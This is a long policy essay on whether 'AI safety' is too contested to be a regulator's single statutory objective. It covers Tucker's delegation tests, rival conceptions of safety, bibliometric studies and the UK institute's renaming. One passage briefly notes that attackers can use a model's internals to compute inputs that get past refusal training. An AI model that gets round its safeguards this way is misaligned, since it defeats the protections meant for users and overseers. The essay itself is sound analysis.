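# Is "AI safety" too contested to be a regulator's single statutory objective?

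## What a single statutory objective is for, and the case against "AI safety" as one

A statutory objective, or mandate, is the purpose that a legislature sets in law for a public body. Politicians, courts and voters can later judge the body's actions against it. Many regulators have several objectives, but a regulator with only one doesn't have to weigh it against others. As governments begin to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), "AI safety" is an obvious candidate for a single objective because few people oppose it and it fits into one clause of a bill. Critics argue that the phrase hides disagreements that only elected politicians should settle.

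Suppose a legislature passes an act whose one operative sentence is "The agency shall ensure AI safety." The act creates an agency, makes AI its field, and gives it the job of preventing something bad rather than helping the industry grow. It leaves open whether software that unfairly turns down loan applicants is unsafe, whether the agency should go after a criminal who commits fraud with a model that works exactly as designed, and whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is low enough.

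Article 32 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, comes fairly close to that sentence, though like other real laws it contains more. Headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety", it requires companies to ensure the safety of AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power (Park 2026, *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*). They must do this by identifying, assessing and reducing risks over the system's whole life, and by running a risk management system that monitors and responds to accidents. The article does not define safety. It leaves the amount of computing power to a presidential decree and the methods to the Minister of Science and ICT. The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any Korean model had used when Park wrote, and added two conditions: the system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be capable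 of broadly affecting human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The inclusion of fundamental rights is notable because the OECD gives a narrower list for the AI Safety Institute, which the same Act provides for, describing it as a body that protects citizens' lives, bodies and property. The Act's purpose article, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), is wider than either, since it covers human rights and dignity, quality of life and national competitiveness. Korea therefore does not have a single safety objective, but its example shows how much the people who work out the details of a safety duty can decide. A neighbouring article requires companies to ensure the "safety and trustworthiness" of AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, partly through plans to protect "users". In the ministry's guidelines,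 Park explains, the user of a hiring tool is the company that buys it. The duty to protect users therefore does not cover a job applicant whom the tool rejects.

### Why legislatures delegate

The Korean ministry answers to an elected president, so voters have some influence over that interpretation of "user". They would have much less if the interpretation came from an independent agency, a public body whose day-to-day decisions elected politicians cannot direct.

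Expertise is the usual reason given for delegating decisions to a regulator, but it does not explain why politicians should be unable to overrule that regulator. Few members of parliament can evaluate a language model, so they need specialists who can. But as Paul Tucker, who spent some thirty years at the Bank of England, points out in *Unelected Power* (2018), those specialists could publicly advise a politician who then decides.

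Tucker's own answer is credible commitment. Some policies work only if people believe that the government will stick to them. A government may sincerely promise low inflation, but be tempted to make credit cheaper shortly before an election. Firms and workers expect this, so they discount the promise from the start. Officials who never stand for election, and whose professional reputation depends on delivering the mandate, can make the same promise and be believed. Tucker had central banks and financial regulators in mind, but AI plausibly has a similar problem. A government that has promised to hold back dangerous systems may find it very hard to hold back one that a large domestic company is about to release.

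Agencies are insulated from politics to different degrees, and Tucker's most demanding tests are for those insulated from both the executive and the legislature. A fully independent agency controls its own instruments, its heads have job security, and it does not depend on a yearly budget vote. The US Environmental Protection Agency does not qualify, because the president has day-to-day leverage over it. Neither does the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which goes to Congress for money every year.

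### Tucker's tests

On whether to delegate to such an agency, Tucker's tests come down to these:

- The public's preferences about the purpose are broadly settled. Tucker's contrast is between financial stability, which passes, and environmental policy, which does not.
- There is a problem of credible commitment.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution (who gains and who loses) or about society's high-level values. Tax and social security therefore stay with politicians.

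The commitment test is not enough on its own. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker observes that commitment problems occur in every part of government, so a legislature that considered only them could justify handing almost everything to technocrats. The test about distribution and values is what limits delegation.

The book's full list of seven criteria, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, also requires that people can be confident the agency's instruments will work, with a community of outside experts able to check. An AI regulator might struggle to meet that requirement however "safety" is defined. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers could argue that their most capable models are safe, notes that it is still unclear which hazardous events they should look for.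 This is a gap in knowledge, so it could remain even if a legislature wrote a precise mandate.

Tucker's main requirement for delegation is that the legislature, after public debate, set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. If officials keep their commitment because their reputation depends on it, other people have to be able to tell whether they kept it. A specific objective also limits what politicians can do through appointments. Tucker's example is the SEC, which has to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help companies raise capital. Its mandate doesn't rank the three, so policy could change a lot without Congress amending it. In 2018 Tucker described a new chair who planned to shift the emphasis towards raising capital.

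This is why a single objective is appealing. If an agency must have several, Tucker wants them strictly ranked, so that it pursues a lower one only after satisfying those above it. A reviewer in The American Interest picks out the book's example of a delegation gone wrong, the US Federal Housing Finance Agency. Congress charged it with extending home ownership, limiting downside risks and protecting the stability of the financial system. These goals conflict, and the reviewer complains that Congress merely handed the conflict to an agency. Critics of an "AI safety" mandate make much the same complaint, except that the competing purposes would all fall under the single word "safety".

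All of this depends on separating the choice of goal from the choice of means. In the economists' terms that Money and Banking uses, central banks have instrument independence but not goal independence. The legislature names the goal, such as stable prices, and the bank sets interest rates to pursue it. An AI regulator's instruments might include compulsory testing, incident reports, licences and orders to withdraw a product. Suppose it orders developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. If the legislature has named mass-casualty attacks as the harm to prevent, the regulator has chosen only a means. Under a bare duty to ensure AI safety, the same order also settles part of the goal, because the staff who check those tests could have been checking for fraud or discrimination instead.

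Tucker rejects the old hope of a neat division between politics and administration, and thinks that only politics can determine what counts as political. He also offers a way to repair a vague goal. He thought "managing the credit cycle" did not give a central bank an objective that could be monitored, so he proposed a standard of resilience instead, which would require the financial system to keep its core services running under stress, to a degree that politicians set or at least approve.

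### Hazard, harm, risk and safety

Whether "AI safety" can serve as a clear goal depends on what is in the word, and safety engineers have worked out its parts. A hazard, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm; the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. Gallie

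The philosopher W. B. Gallie opened *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) by remarking that people can argue over whether a picture is painted in oils while agreeing on what "painted in oils" means. The same is mostly true of "hazard" and "risk". Two engineers may disagree about how likely a crash is and still mean the same thing by "risk".

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) adapts this to AI as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". One of Habli's examples is a self-driving car that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading is the hazard, and injury to a pedestrian would be the harm. The risk depends on how often such misreadings lead to injuries and how bad the injuries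 are, and the car is safe if that risk is acceptable.

Nobody can apply Habli's definition without first specifying what "harm" and "unacceptable" mean. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain that safety engineers have traditionally counted damage to human health, property and the environment as harm, and that writers on AI now count much more. They also say that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists and that deciding what is acceptable involves value judgements. For Habli, the missing details are "to whom" and "given what else".

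A little arithmetic shows why measurement will not supply the answer. Take two imaginary systems. One has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and the other has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, they are equal:

0.01 × 10 = 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year.

Some people would treat the two alike. Others would think the rare disaster much worse, because a community can absorb ten deaths and may not recover from ten thousand. Better data would make the probabilities more precise, but a regulator would still have to decide which of these people is right, and whether 0.1 deaths a year is acceptable in return for what the systems do. A value choice here means a decision that facts alone cannot settle, because it depends on whose interests count and how much.

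### One concept, rival conceptions

People who define AI safety differently are still, in some sense, talking about the same thing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) applies the philosophical distinction between a concept and a conception to AI safety. A concept is a general idea that nearly everyone accepts, such as justice, and a conception is a worked-out interpretation of it, such as justice as reward for merit. Nearly everyone accepts that AI should not do unacceptable harm, but their conceptions of AI safety differ on which harms those are.

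Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a broad definition of AI safety that covers any work aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They contrast this with a tendency among researchers to reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. They are writing about the boundary of a research field, but a regulator would face the same choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told the journalist Reed Albergotti that preventing extinction and making banks' AI lend fairly need different names (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*).

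The dispute over "AI safety" may be more than ordinary confusion about a word. Gallie thought that some concepts, among them art, democracy and social justice, are "essentially contested", meaning that using them properly inevitably involves endless disputes about what their proper use is. He explained the idea with an invented sport, similar to skittles, that has no points and no referee. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each has supporters who sincerely call it the champions. None of the supporters is misusing the word, and no rule could settle their argument.

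Under Gallie's conditions, a contested concept must express approval of an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently, and it must be open to change as circumstances change. The rival users must also know that others contest their use. These conditions don't distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, where people use one word for two different things and would stop arguing if they noticed. So Gallie added that all sides must trace the concept to an original example whose authority they accept, and that their competition must plausibly help sustain that example's achievement. In the invented sport, every team learned the game from the same admired players.

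Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, complains that lawyers use "essentially contested" to mean "very hotly contested". On his account, people argue about the borderline cases of a vague word like "blue" but about the central cases of an essentially contested one, as when some people take the United States to be a model democracy and others do not.

AI safety easily meets most of Gallie's conditions. It is less clear that the competing conceptions derive from a shared original. Fearnley and Habli describe a clear trend of treating AI safety as closely aligned with safety engineering, and that tradition could be the original. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it unfortunate to see AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. If there is no shared original, Yudkowsky may be right that one name covers two projects, and a legislature could resolve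 much of the dispute by naming the project it wants. If there is one, a statutory definition will not end the dispute, though it can still settle which conception the agency must apply.

Being contested does not by itself make a term unfit for law. Legislatures write statutes about discrimination, privacy, property and competition, all of which are on Waldron's list of terms that legal scholars have called essentially contested. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, argues that long dispute over a concept can enrich it and is no reason to condemn it. Critics of a safety mandate therefore need a further argument about who gets to choose between conceptions of safety.

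### The objection in steps

Set out in full, their argument runs like this:

1. "AI safety" has rival conceptions, which give different answers about which systems are unsafe.
2. The choice between those conceptions is a value choice.
3. A legislature that writes only "ensure AI safety" has not made that choice.
4. The regulator cannot act without making it, so the regulator must make it.
5. A delegation of this kind fails Tucker's tests, because an unelected body makes big choices about values and distribution, in pursuit of a purpose that the public has not settled and that nobody can monitor.

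The dispute over harms bears mainly on premises 1 and 5, and it supplies the plainest rival conceptions of safety. It also affects who is protected, because different harms fall on different people, and a regulator with limited staff that puts one harm first protects one group ahead of another. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, study corporate talk about the safety of generative AI as an artifact of power. If companies have already shaped what people take "safety" to mean, a regulator that uses the word in its most familiar sense may be adopting the industry's choice without noticing.

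The dispute over safety and security is also part of the case for premise 1, and it matters to premise 3. Habli separates the two by intent, calling unintended harm a safety incident and malicious harm a security event. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly defines safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes. On that reading, a safety mandate doesn't cover a terrorist who gets help from a model, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include such a case. If everyone drew the line where Habli does, a legislature would decide something substantial by choosing the word "safety", and premise 3 would be too strong. As long as people draw it in different places, choosing the word settles less than the legislature may have supposed.

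The dispute over acceptable risk is the best support for premise 2, because it would remain even if everyone agreed on which harms count. It also supports premise 4. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, calls for risk thresholds that reflect the types and severity of harm in each sector. If that is right, acceptable risk must be decided again for each new use of the technology, and a legislature cannot settle it once. Still, the "must" in premise 4 is open to challenge. In Korea, the president's decree and the minister's guidelines filled the gap, and both come from officials whom voters can hold accountable, at least indirectly.

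A legislature can address premise 3 directly by writing more into the law, as some US states have done by defining catastrophic risk. How much that helps depends on which of the three disputes the added text settles.

Premise 5 depends on how strictly one reads Tucker, whose third test forbids only *big* choices. The reviewer in The American Interest notes that Tucker admits legislatures almost never specify a goal as clearly as his criteria require, and that he offers the criteria as a guide to good practice and does not mean to forbid every delegation that falls short. Money and Banking finds that even the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, does not fully satisfy the criteria, but still considers the case for its independence compelling. Baltensperger (2018), in a review of the book, is stricter about vagueness, warning that unclear objectives may in effect give officials unconstrained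 discretion. He adds that principles like these are easier to state than to apply.

Among delegations that fail the principles, Tucker distinguishes those that could satisfy them after a redesign from those that never could. If better drafting could make "AI safety" pass, the remedy is to redraft it, and a legislature that kept the power in political hands would needlessly lose the benefits of commitment. If no drafting could make it pass, Tucker advises leaving the decisions with elected politicians.

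## Which harms count as a matter of safety

A legislature that wanted to improve on "ensure AI safety" would probably start by listing the harms it had in mind. That list would determine whom the regulator protects and which specialists it hires. Researchers disagree about what belongs on it. Some would include a leaked medical record or a sexist hiring tool, while others would reserve the word "safety" for events that could kill thousands of people or end civilisation.

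### All harms, or only catastrophes

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception, any work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety. The rival Catastrophic Conception confines the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if they read it, yet talk and work as though the Catastrophic Conception were true. One of their examples is Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

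Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. They ask what people need the concept of "AI safety" for and which version serves those purposes best, rather than what the term really means. They settle on two purposes: explaining why the established lines of safety research belong to one field, and helping to reduce the harm that AI does.

They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers test whether a model withstands inputs designed to fool it, for example, or try to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. This work has no special connection with catastrophe, so a definition of safety that required such a connection would exclude much of the established field. It would also hide the causes that different harms share. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions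 because of the text it learned from.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how much harm two imaginary research communities would prevent. In the first, people rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and consult anyone who knows how to prevent it. In the second, people consider only catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the second community to prevent less harm overall, because it will pass over some worthwhile projects and keep useful experts out of political discussions. They add that focusing only on catastrophes would let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

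Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field of AI safety would not neglect catastrophes, but would stop giving them automatic priority. People will still choose to work on catastrophes if that work prevents more harm than other work, though the two philosophers suspect it does not.

This argument suits a research field better than a regulator. People who choose projects by the right standard should do at least as well with a longer list as with a shorter one. But the standard here is the expected amount of harm prevented, and applying it requires comparing a wrongly refused loan with a small chance of an epidemic. A research field can manage without an agreed comparison because its many funders and thousands of researchers choose their own projects, whereas the head of a regulator has to divide a single budget. For a regulator, the Safety Conception therefore makes every harm eligible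 but postpones the decision about how to weigh them against each other.

Even the Safety Conception leaves some things out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy, and justice for people AI has already harmed, are not mainly about reducing harm. A regulator with this mandate could try to reduce the number of people a benefits system wrongly turns down, but it would be less clear whether the regulator should make sure those people get an explanation or a hearing.

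### How "safety" came to cover so much

Fearnley and Habli explain the widening meaning of "safety" using "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts connected with harm. In the 1970s, for instance, "bullying" meant children deliberately and repeatedly attacking someone less powerful. People later extended the word to milder behaviour (vertical creep), using it for acts that were unintentional or happened only once. They also extended it to different kinds of behaviour (horizontal creep), using it for the behaviour of adults at work and for intimidation online.

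To show that the meaning of "safety" has expanded too, Fearnley and Habli start from the safety engineers' traditional list of what can be harmed: human health, property and the environment. They chose it partly because industry already uses it in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. In this tradition, harm to health has mostly meant death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma, although engineers have also worried about things like cockpit displays that overload a pilot.

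Vertical creep has added milder psychological effects, such as anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. Horizontal creep has added two new kinds of harm, systemic injustice and existential risk. Systemic injustice affects whole communities or institutions, as when biased software disadvantages an ethnic group or fake news undermines trust in democracy. On this account, both sides of the dispute have broadened the meaning of "safety", so supporters of the Catastrophic Conception cannot say that they are only defending the word's original meaning.

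Fearnley and Habli treat existential risk as a new kind of harm because it includes the loss of human agency as well as death. But an attack with an engineered virus that killed a million people would still be harm to human health in the traditional sense. A legislature that adopted the engineers' list of harms unchanged would therefore cover such attacks, unless it also followed those engineers who class deliberate harm as a matter of security rather than safety.

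Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the creep is good or bad overall. They think it encourages people to assess a fuller range of risks. They also see a benefit for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. As the meaning of "safety" broadens, developers have to specify which harms a safety case covers. But they warn that treating everything as a safety issue could leave the concept with no practical meaning. They quote John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, complaining that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". They advise researchers and policymakers to be explicit about which conception they are using. Legislators can do this in a statute's definitions clause.

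Some newer uses of "safety" may conflict with the engineers' use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that safety engineers look for harms that a system could do while meeting its specifications. Much of the AI literature is concerned instead with alignment, which roughly means getting a system to act on people's intentions or values for it. A well-meant specification does not remove the need to assess risk, whether the system is mundane or advanced. For example, software that decides benefit claims exactly as its designers intended can still hurt claimants.

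*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham et al., 2025) argues that safety assessments of AI should extend to psychological harm, citing social media, where evidence of such harm led to new rules. It advises against extending them to systemic harm, because current safety methods could not cope with it. This objection is about what safety engineers can do, so it leaves open how much systemic harm matters. But an agency with a duty to prevent systemic harm might have no instruments that inspire the confidence Tucker requires.

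### One name or several

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wants separate names because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, also told Albergotti that people should be more precise, and that someone worried about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) should talk about deepfakes.

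Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He thinks no agency could do all of that well, and that the people who try to keep criminals from building biological weapons should probably not also check whether an image generator depicts enough ethnic groups. A broad mandate also carries a political risk. One person who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told him that such a mandate would tie uncontroversial work on biological weapons to bitter arguments about content moderation.

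Yudkowsky suspects that some bias researchers are broadening the term to kill off work on extinction. But Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that work on AI safety had always used a broad definition, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems. Albergotti writes that for most of the preceding decade, only a small group of people who worried about catastrophe had used the term. Albergotti, Nelson, and Fearnley and Habli therefore each describe a different starting point for the term, which makes it harder to find the shared original that Gallie required of an essentially contested concept.

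Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, suggests that the looseness of the term is useful. He calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that lets different communities work together from a loose common understanding without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, put civil rights, disruption to jobs and biological security under safety, and people with different worries could support it.

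Wang also gives an example that supports the critics' first premise, that which systems count as unsafe depends on the conception of safety used. The Blueprint treats discrimination as a way a system can be unsafe, while SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, was about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A biased model could therefore satisfy the bill but fail the Blueprint, and a model that followed the Blueprint could still contribute to a catastrophe.

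The idea of a boundary object also suggests why vague mandates are likely to pass a legislature. Members who worry about biased algorithms and members who worry about pandemics can vote for the same clause. If the bill listed the harms, they would have to negotiate the list, but a vague clause leaves that negotiation to the regulator. Wang thinks such vagueness can hide political trade-offs, and he cites American debates about computer chips, where safety and competition with China have merged.

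### What the counts of papers show

Several teams have tried to measure the division between safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study matters such as discrimination, privacy and accountability. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic papers for work that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates, kept 383 and sorted those into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that throws a model off. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included papers on existential risk. They conclude that people are wrong to associate AI safety mainly with existential risk, and call for a pluralist conception.

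The search terms explain part of this result, since a search for "robust" will find a lot of research on robustness. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where some of the people most worried about catastrophe discuss their work. Still, the review shows that a large body of respectable research with "safety" among its aims has little to do with extinction.

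*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines who writes papers with whom in the two fields. It covers 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, selected from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences using keywords and then a language model. Papers and authors were labelled "mixed" if keywords from both fields appeared in the work. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

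Roytburg and Miller's other results make the gap look smaller. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers (51%) counted as mixed. They emphasise that a few well-connected people hold the two communities together, because the top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels, because a few busy authors connect almost everyone in academic networks, whatever the subject.

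*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how far AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, on how much they engaged with the other field and how much they combined the two. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers fell under "radical confrontation", in which researchers try to discredit the other side, so the public quarrel between the fields rarely appears in the research. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to fall into this category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but their scores cannot distinguish a refusal from a specialist paper that had no reason to mention the other field.

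Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. The study used a narrow definition of safety, close to the Catastrophic Conception, because companies follow it in their own safety frameworks. Even so, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming by models or methods of controlling them. Only 11.3% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Mentions of catastrophic risk did not count towards these figures. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

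Silva and Oduro read these figures as evidence that the field's idea of humanity leaves out Black people. They argue that whether a harm is classed as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed and has little to do with how severe it is. The figures for race fit that reading. But the low count for catastrophic risk suggests that conference papers are a poor guide to what safety researchers worry about, partly because many of those researchers publish on their own websites. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about understanding models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well. Researchers can use these methods against bias as well as bioterrorism, which supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point that technical safety work has no special connection with catastrophe.

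None of these studies can establish where safety ends, because each team had to define safety before it could count anything. Roytburg and Miller's safety category, for example, is wider than Silva and Oduro's because it includes work on robustness and on explaining what models do. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and call the definitions their main design decision.

### Whether a statute can draw the line

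These researchers all wrote down a definition and used it to sort thousands of papers. Roytburg and Miller's keywords placed 5,833 of their 6,442 papers wholly on one side or the other. They had designed the keywords to separate the fields, so the result is little evidence of where the true boundary of safety lies, but it does show that a written definition can deal with most cases. The disagreement among researchers is therefore weak evidence that a statute could not draw a line.

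A difference between research fields and laws also weakens the inference. Nobody has the authority to settle what a field is about, so its members can argue about it indefinitely. A legislature can decide what its regulator is responsible for without settling what safety is. In the United States, OSHA deals with injuries at work and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission deals with discrimination, so someone who sincerely believes that a racist workplace is unsafe can still tell which agency handles the complaint.

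A law that defines harms by their size will still face some hard cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that the same fault in the goals developers give a system might do modest damage in one case and enormous damage in another. It would be odd to call the fault a hazard only once the damage reached billions of dollars. A regulator that wants to prevent disasters has to look at faults before it knows how large their consequences will be, so it will examine some systems whose faults would never have caused a disaster. It will need some discretion over which systems to examine, but this discretion is much narrower than the freedom to decide whether discrimination is a safety matter.

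Disagreement among researchers matters more if the legislature leaves "safety" undefined. The regulator has to hire AI experts, and most will come from one community or the other. If researchers mainly work with people like themselves, as Roytburg and Miller found, a chief scientist from either community will probably recruit from it, and the agency will adopt that community's idea of safety. Borrowing from industry would have a similar effect. Silva and Oduro report that most companies' frameworks for their most advanced models, except Nvidia's and Cohere's, contain no trigger for discriminatory harm. A regulator that started from those frameworks would end up with something like the Catastrophic Conception without the legislature having chosen it.

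### One budget under four definitions

Suppose a regulator spends half of its $10 million annual budget on testing whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon, and half on auditing the software that welfare offices use to decide benefit claims. How the regulator can spend that money then depends on how Parliament defines safety.

| Definition | $5 million for weapons tests | $5 million for benefit audits |
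|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Conception | Stays, and gains the audit money | Goes, because a wrongly refused claim is not a catastrophe |
| Engineers' traditional list: health, property, environment | Stays, provided that deliberate attacks count | Mostly goes. Auditors could look for refusals that damage someone's health, for instance by ending payments for a carer |
| The same list plus psychological harm, as Fearnley and colleagues propose | Stays, on the same condition | Partly stays. Auditors could also look for severe distress, but not for a pattern of refusals that falls on one ethnic group, if that counts as systemic harm |
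| Safety Conception | Stays, in an amount that the regulator decides | Stays, in an amount that the regulator decides, and covers discrimination |

Under the Safety Conception the regulator has to set the split, and some invented figures show what that involves. Say that another $1 million of testing would lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 1 in 100,000, while another $1 million of auditing would prevent 2,000 wrongful refusals a year. The testing would prevent

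10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 expected deaths a year.

Testing and audits are equally worthwhile if one death is as bad as 2,000 ÷ 0.1 = 20,000 wrongful refusals. If the head of the agency thinks a death is worse than that, the agency should move money from audits to testing, and if less bad, from testing to audits.

Better evidence could change the break-even point. If it showed that the extra testing lowered the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000, the break-even point would fall to 2,000 refusals. But evidence can't determine how many refusals are as bad as a death. Governments already make such comparisons when they put a money value on the deaths that a safer road would avoid, so a legislature could set a rate or tell the regulator to use an official one. An instruction to "ensure AI safety" includes no rate, so the head of the agency would have to choose one, and that choice would decide how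 much protection benefit claimants get compared with the general public. This looks like the kind of choice about distribution that Tucker wants to leave to politicians.

Under the narrower definitions, the legislature makes that choice instead of the regulator. Under the Catastrophic Conception, benefit claimants get nothing from this agency, but they know which politicians are responsible, and those politicians can decide whether another body should protect them. A legislature could have one agency do both kinds of work and set the budget for each in law, so that the agency doesn't decide the balance, but the agency would then have two objectives.

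## Safety or security: how the name of the mandate changes the work

Under the engineers' list of harms, the weapons tests in that example keep their funding only if deliberate attacks count as a safety matter. Habli, who distinguishes safety from security by intent, would class such attacks as security. A legislature therefore has to choose between "safety" and "security" and define the word it chooses. The British and American governments have both recently dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

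### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) traces the distinction to two threat models, or assumptions about whether harm will come from a flaw or an attacker. The assumption affects what counts as a good test. Training language models to refuse dangerous requests reduces accidental harm, but an attacker with access to a model's internal workings can use them to calculate an input that gets past the refusals. A model that might pass a test of ordinary questions would therefore fail one that included such an attack.

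Safety and security work overlap, because a successful attack produces the same behaviour that safety training aims to prevent. Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whether someone got them by tricking the model or by simply asking.

Safety and security can conflict. If the power fails in an office building, a safety engineer wants the electric locks to open so people can get out, while a security guard wants them to stay shut so thieves can't get in. Similarly, a remote off switch lets a developer stop an AI model that malfunctions, but a customer who depends on the model may see the switch as a weakness. The developer, or a hacker who has broken into the developer's systems, could turn the model off when the customer most needs it.

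"Security" can also mean national security, the protection of the state and its interests. An agency with that purpose might want its own country to have the most powerful AI as soon as possible. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians who treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security create an almost irresistible argument against regulation, because they make a policy choice with several reasonable answers look like a question of national survival. It points out that OpenAI and Google both used such language when the US government asked for views on its AI Action Plan. This criticism applies much less to "security" in the engineers' sense, because a rule requiring developers to protect their models from attackers is itself a regulation.

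### One word in Chinese

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity and several branches of safety engineering as fields whose Chinese names all share this root, and proposes a separate term to distinguish safety from security. It uses as its example the British institute's change of name, which a word-for-word Chinese translation would not show.

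If Britain and China agreed to cooperate on "AI safety" and the Chinese version used *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, Chinese officials could reasonably read it as covering cyberattacks, while British officials thought they had agreed to work on accidents. Translators into English have to pick one meaning. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which studies how texts from the United States, the EU and China turn AI into a security issue, counts 196 uses of *anquan* in the Chinese texts and finds it among their most central terms. The paper translates it as "safety", so someone reading only the English could not tell how many of those uses were about hostile states. As with Wang's boundary objects, the ambiguity probably makes an agreement easier to sign, but it also makes it harder to say later who has broken the agreement.

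### The British institute

In November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit, the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate risks from the most capable models. Its original aim, as quoted by eWeek, was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. But Meyer (2025), in Fortune, describes it as concerned mainly with chemical and biological weapons and the loss of human control over a superintelligent AI, and partly with misinformation and bias.

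On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's concerns as weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

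In the same release, Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements fit with the decision on bias only if the institute had been doing little about bias. In that case, the government mostly withdrew a promise to work on it, though people worried about discrimination might have relied on that promise. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the concern about the decision.

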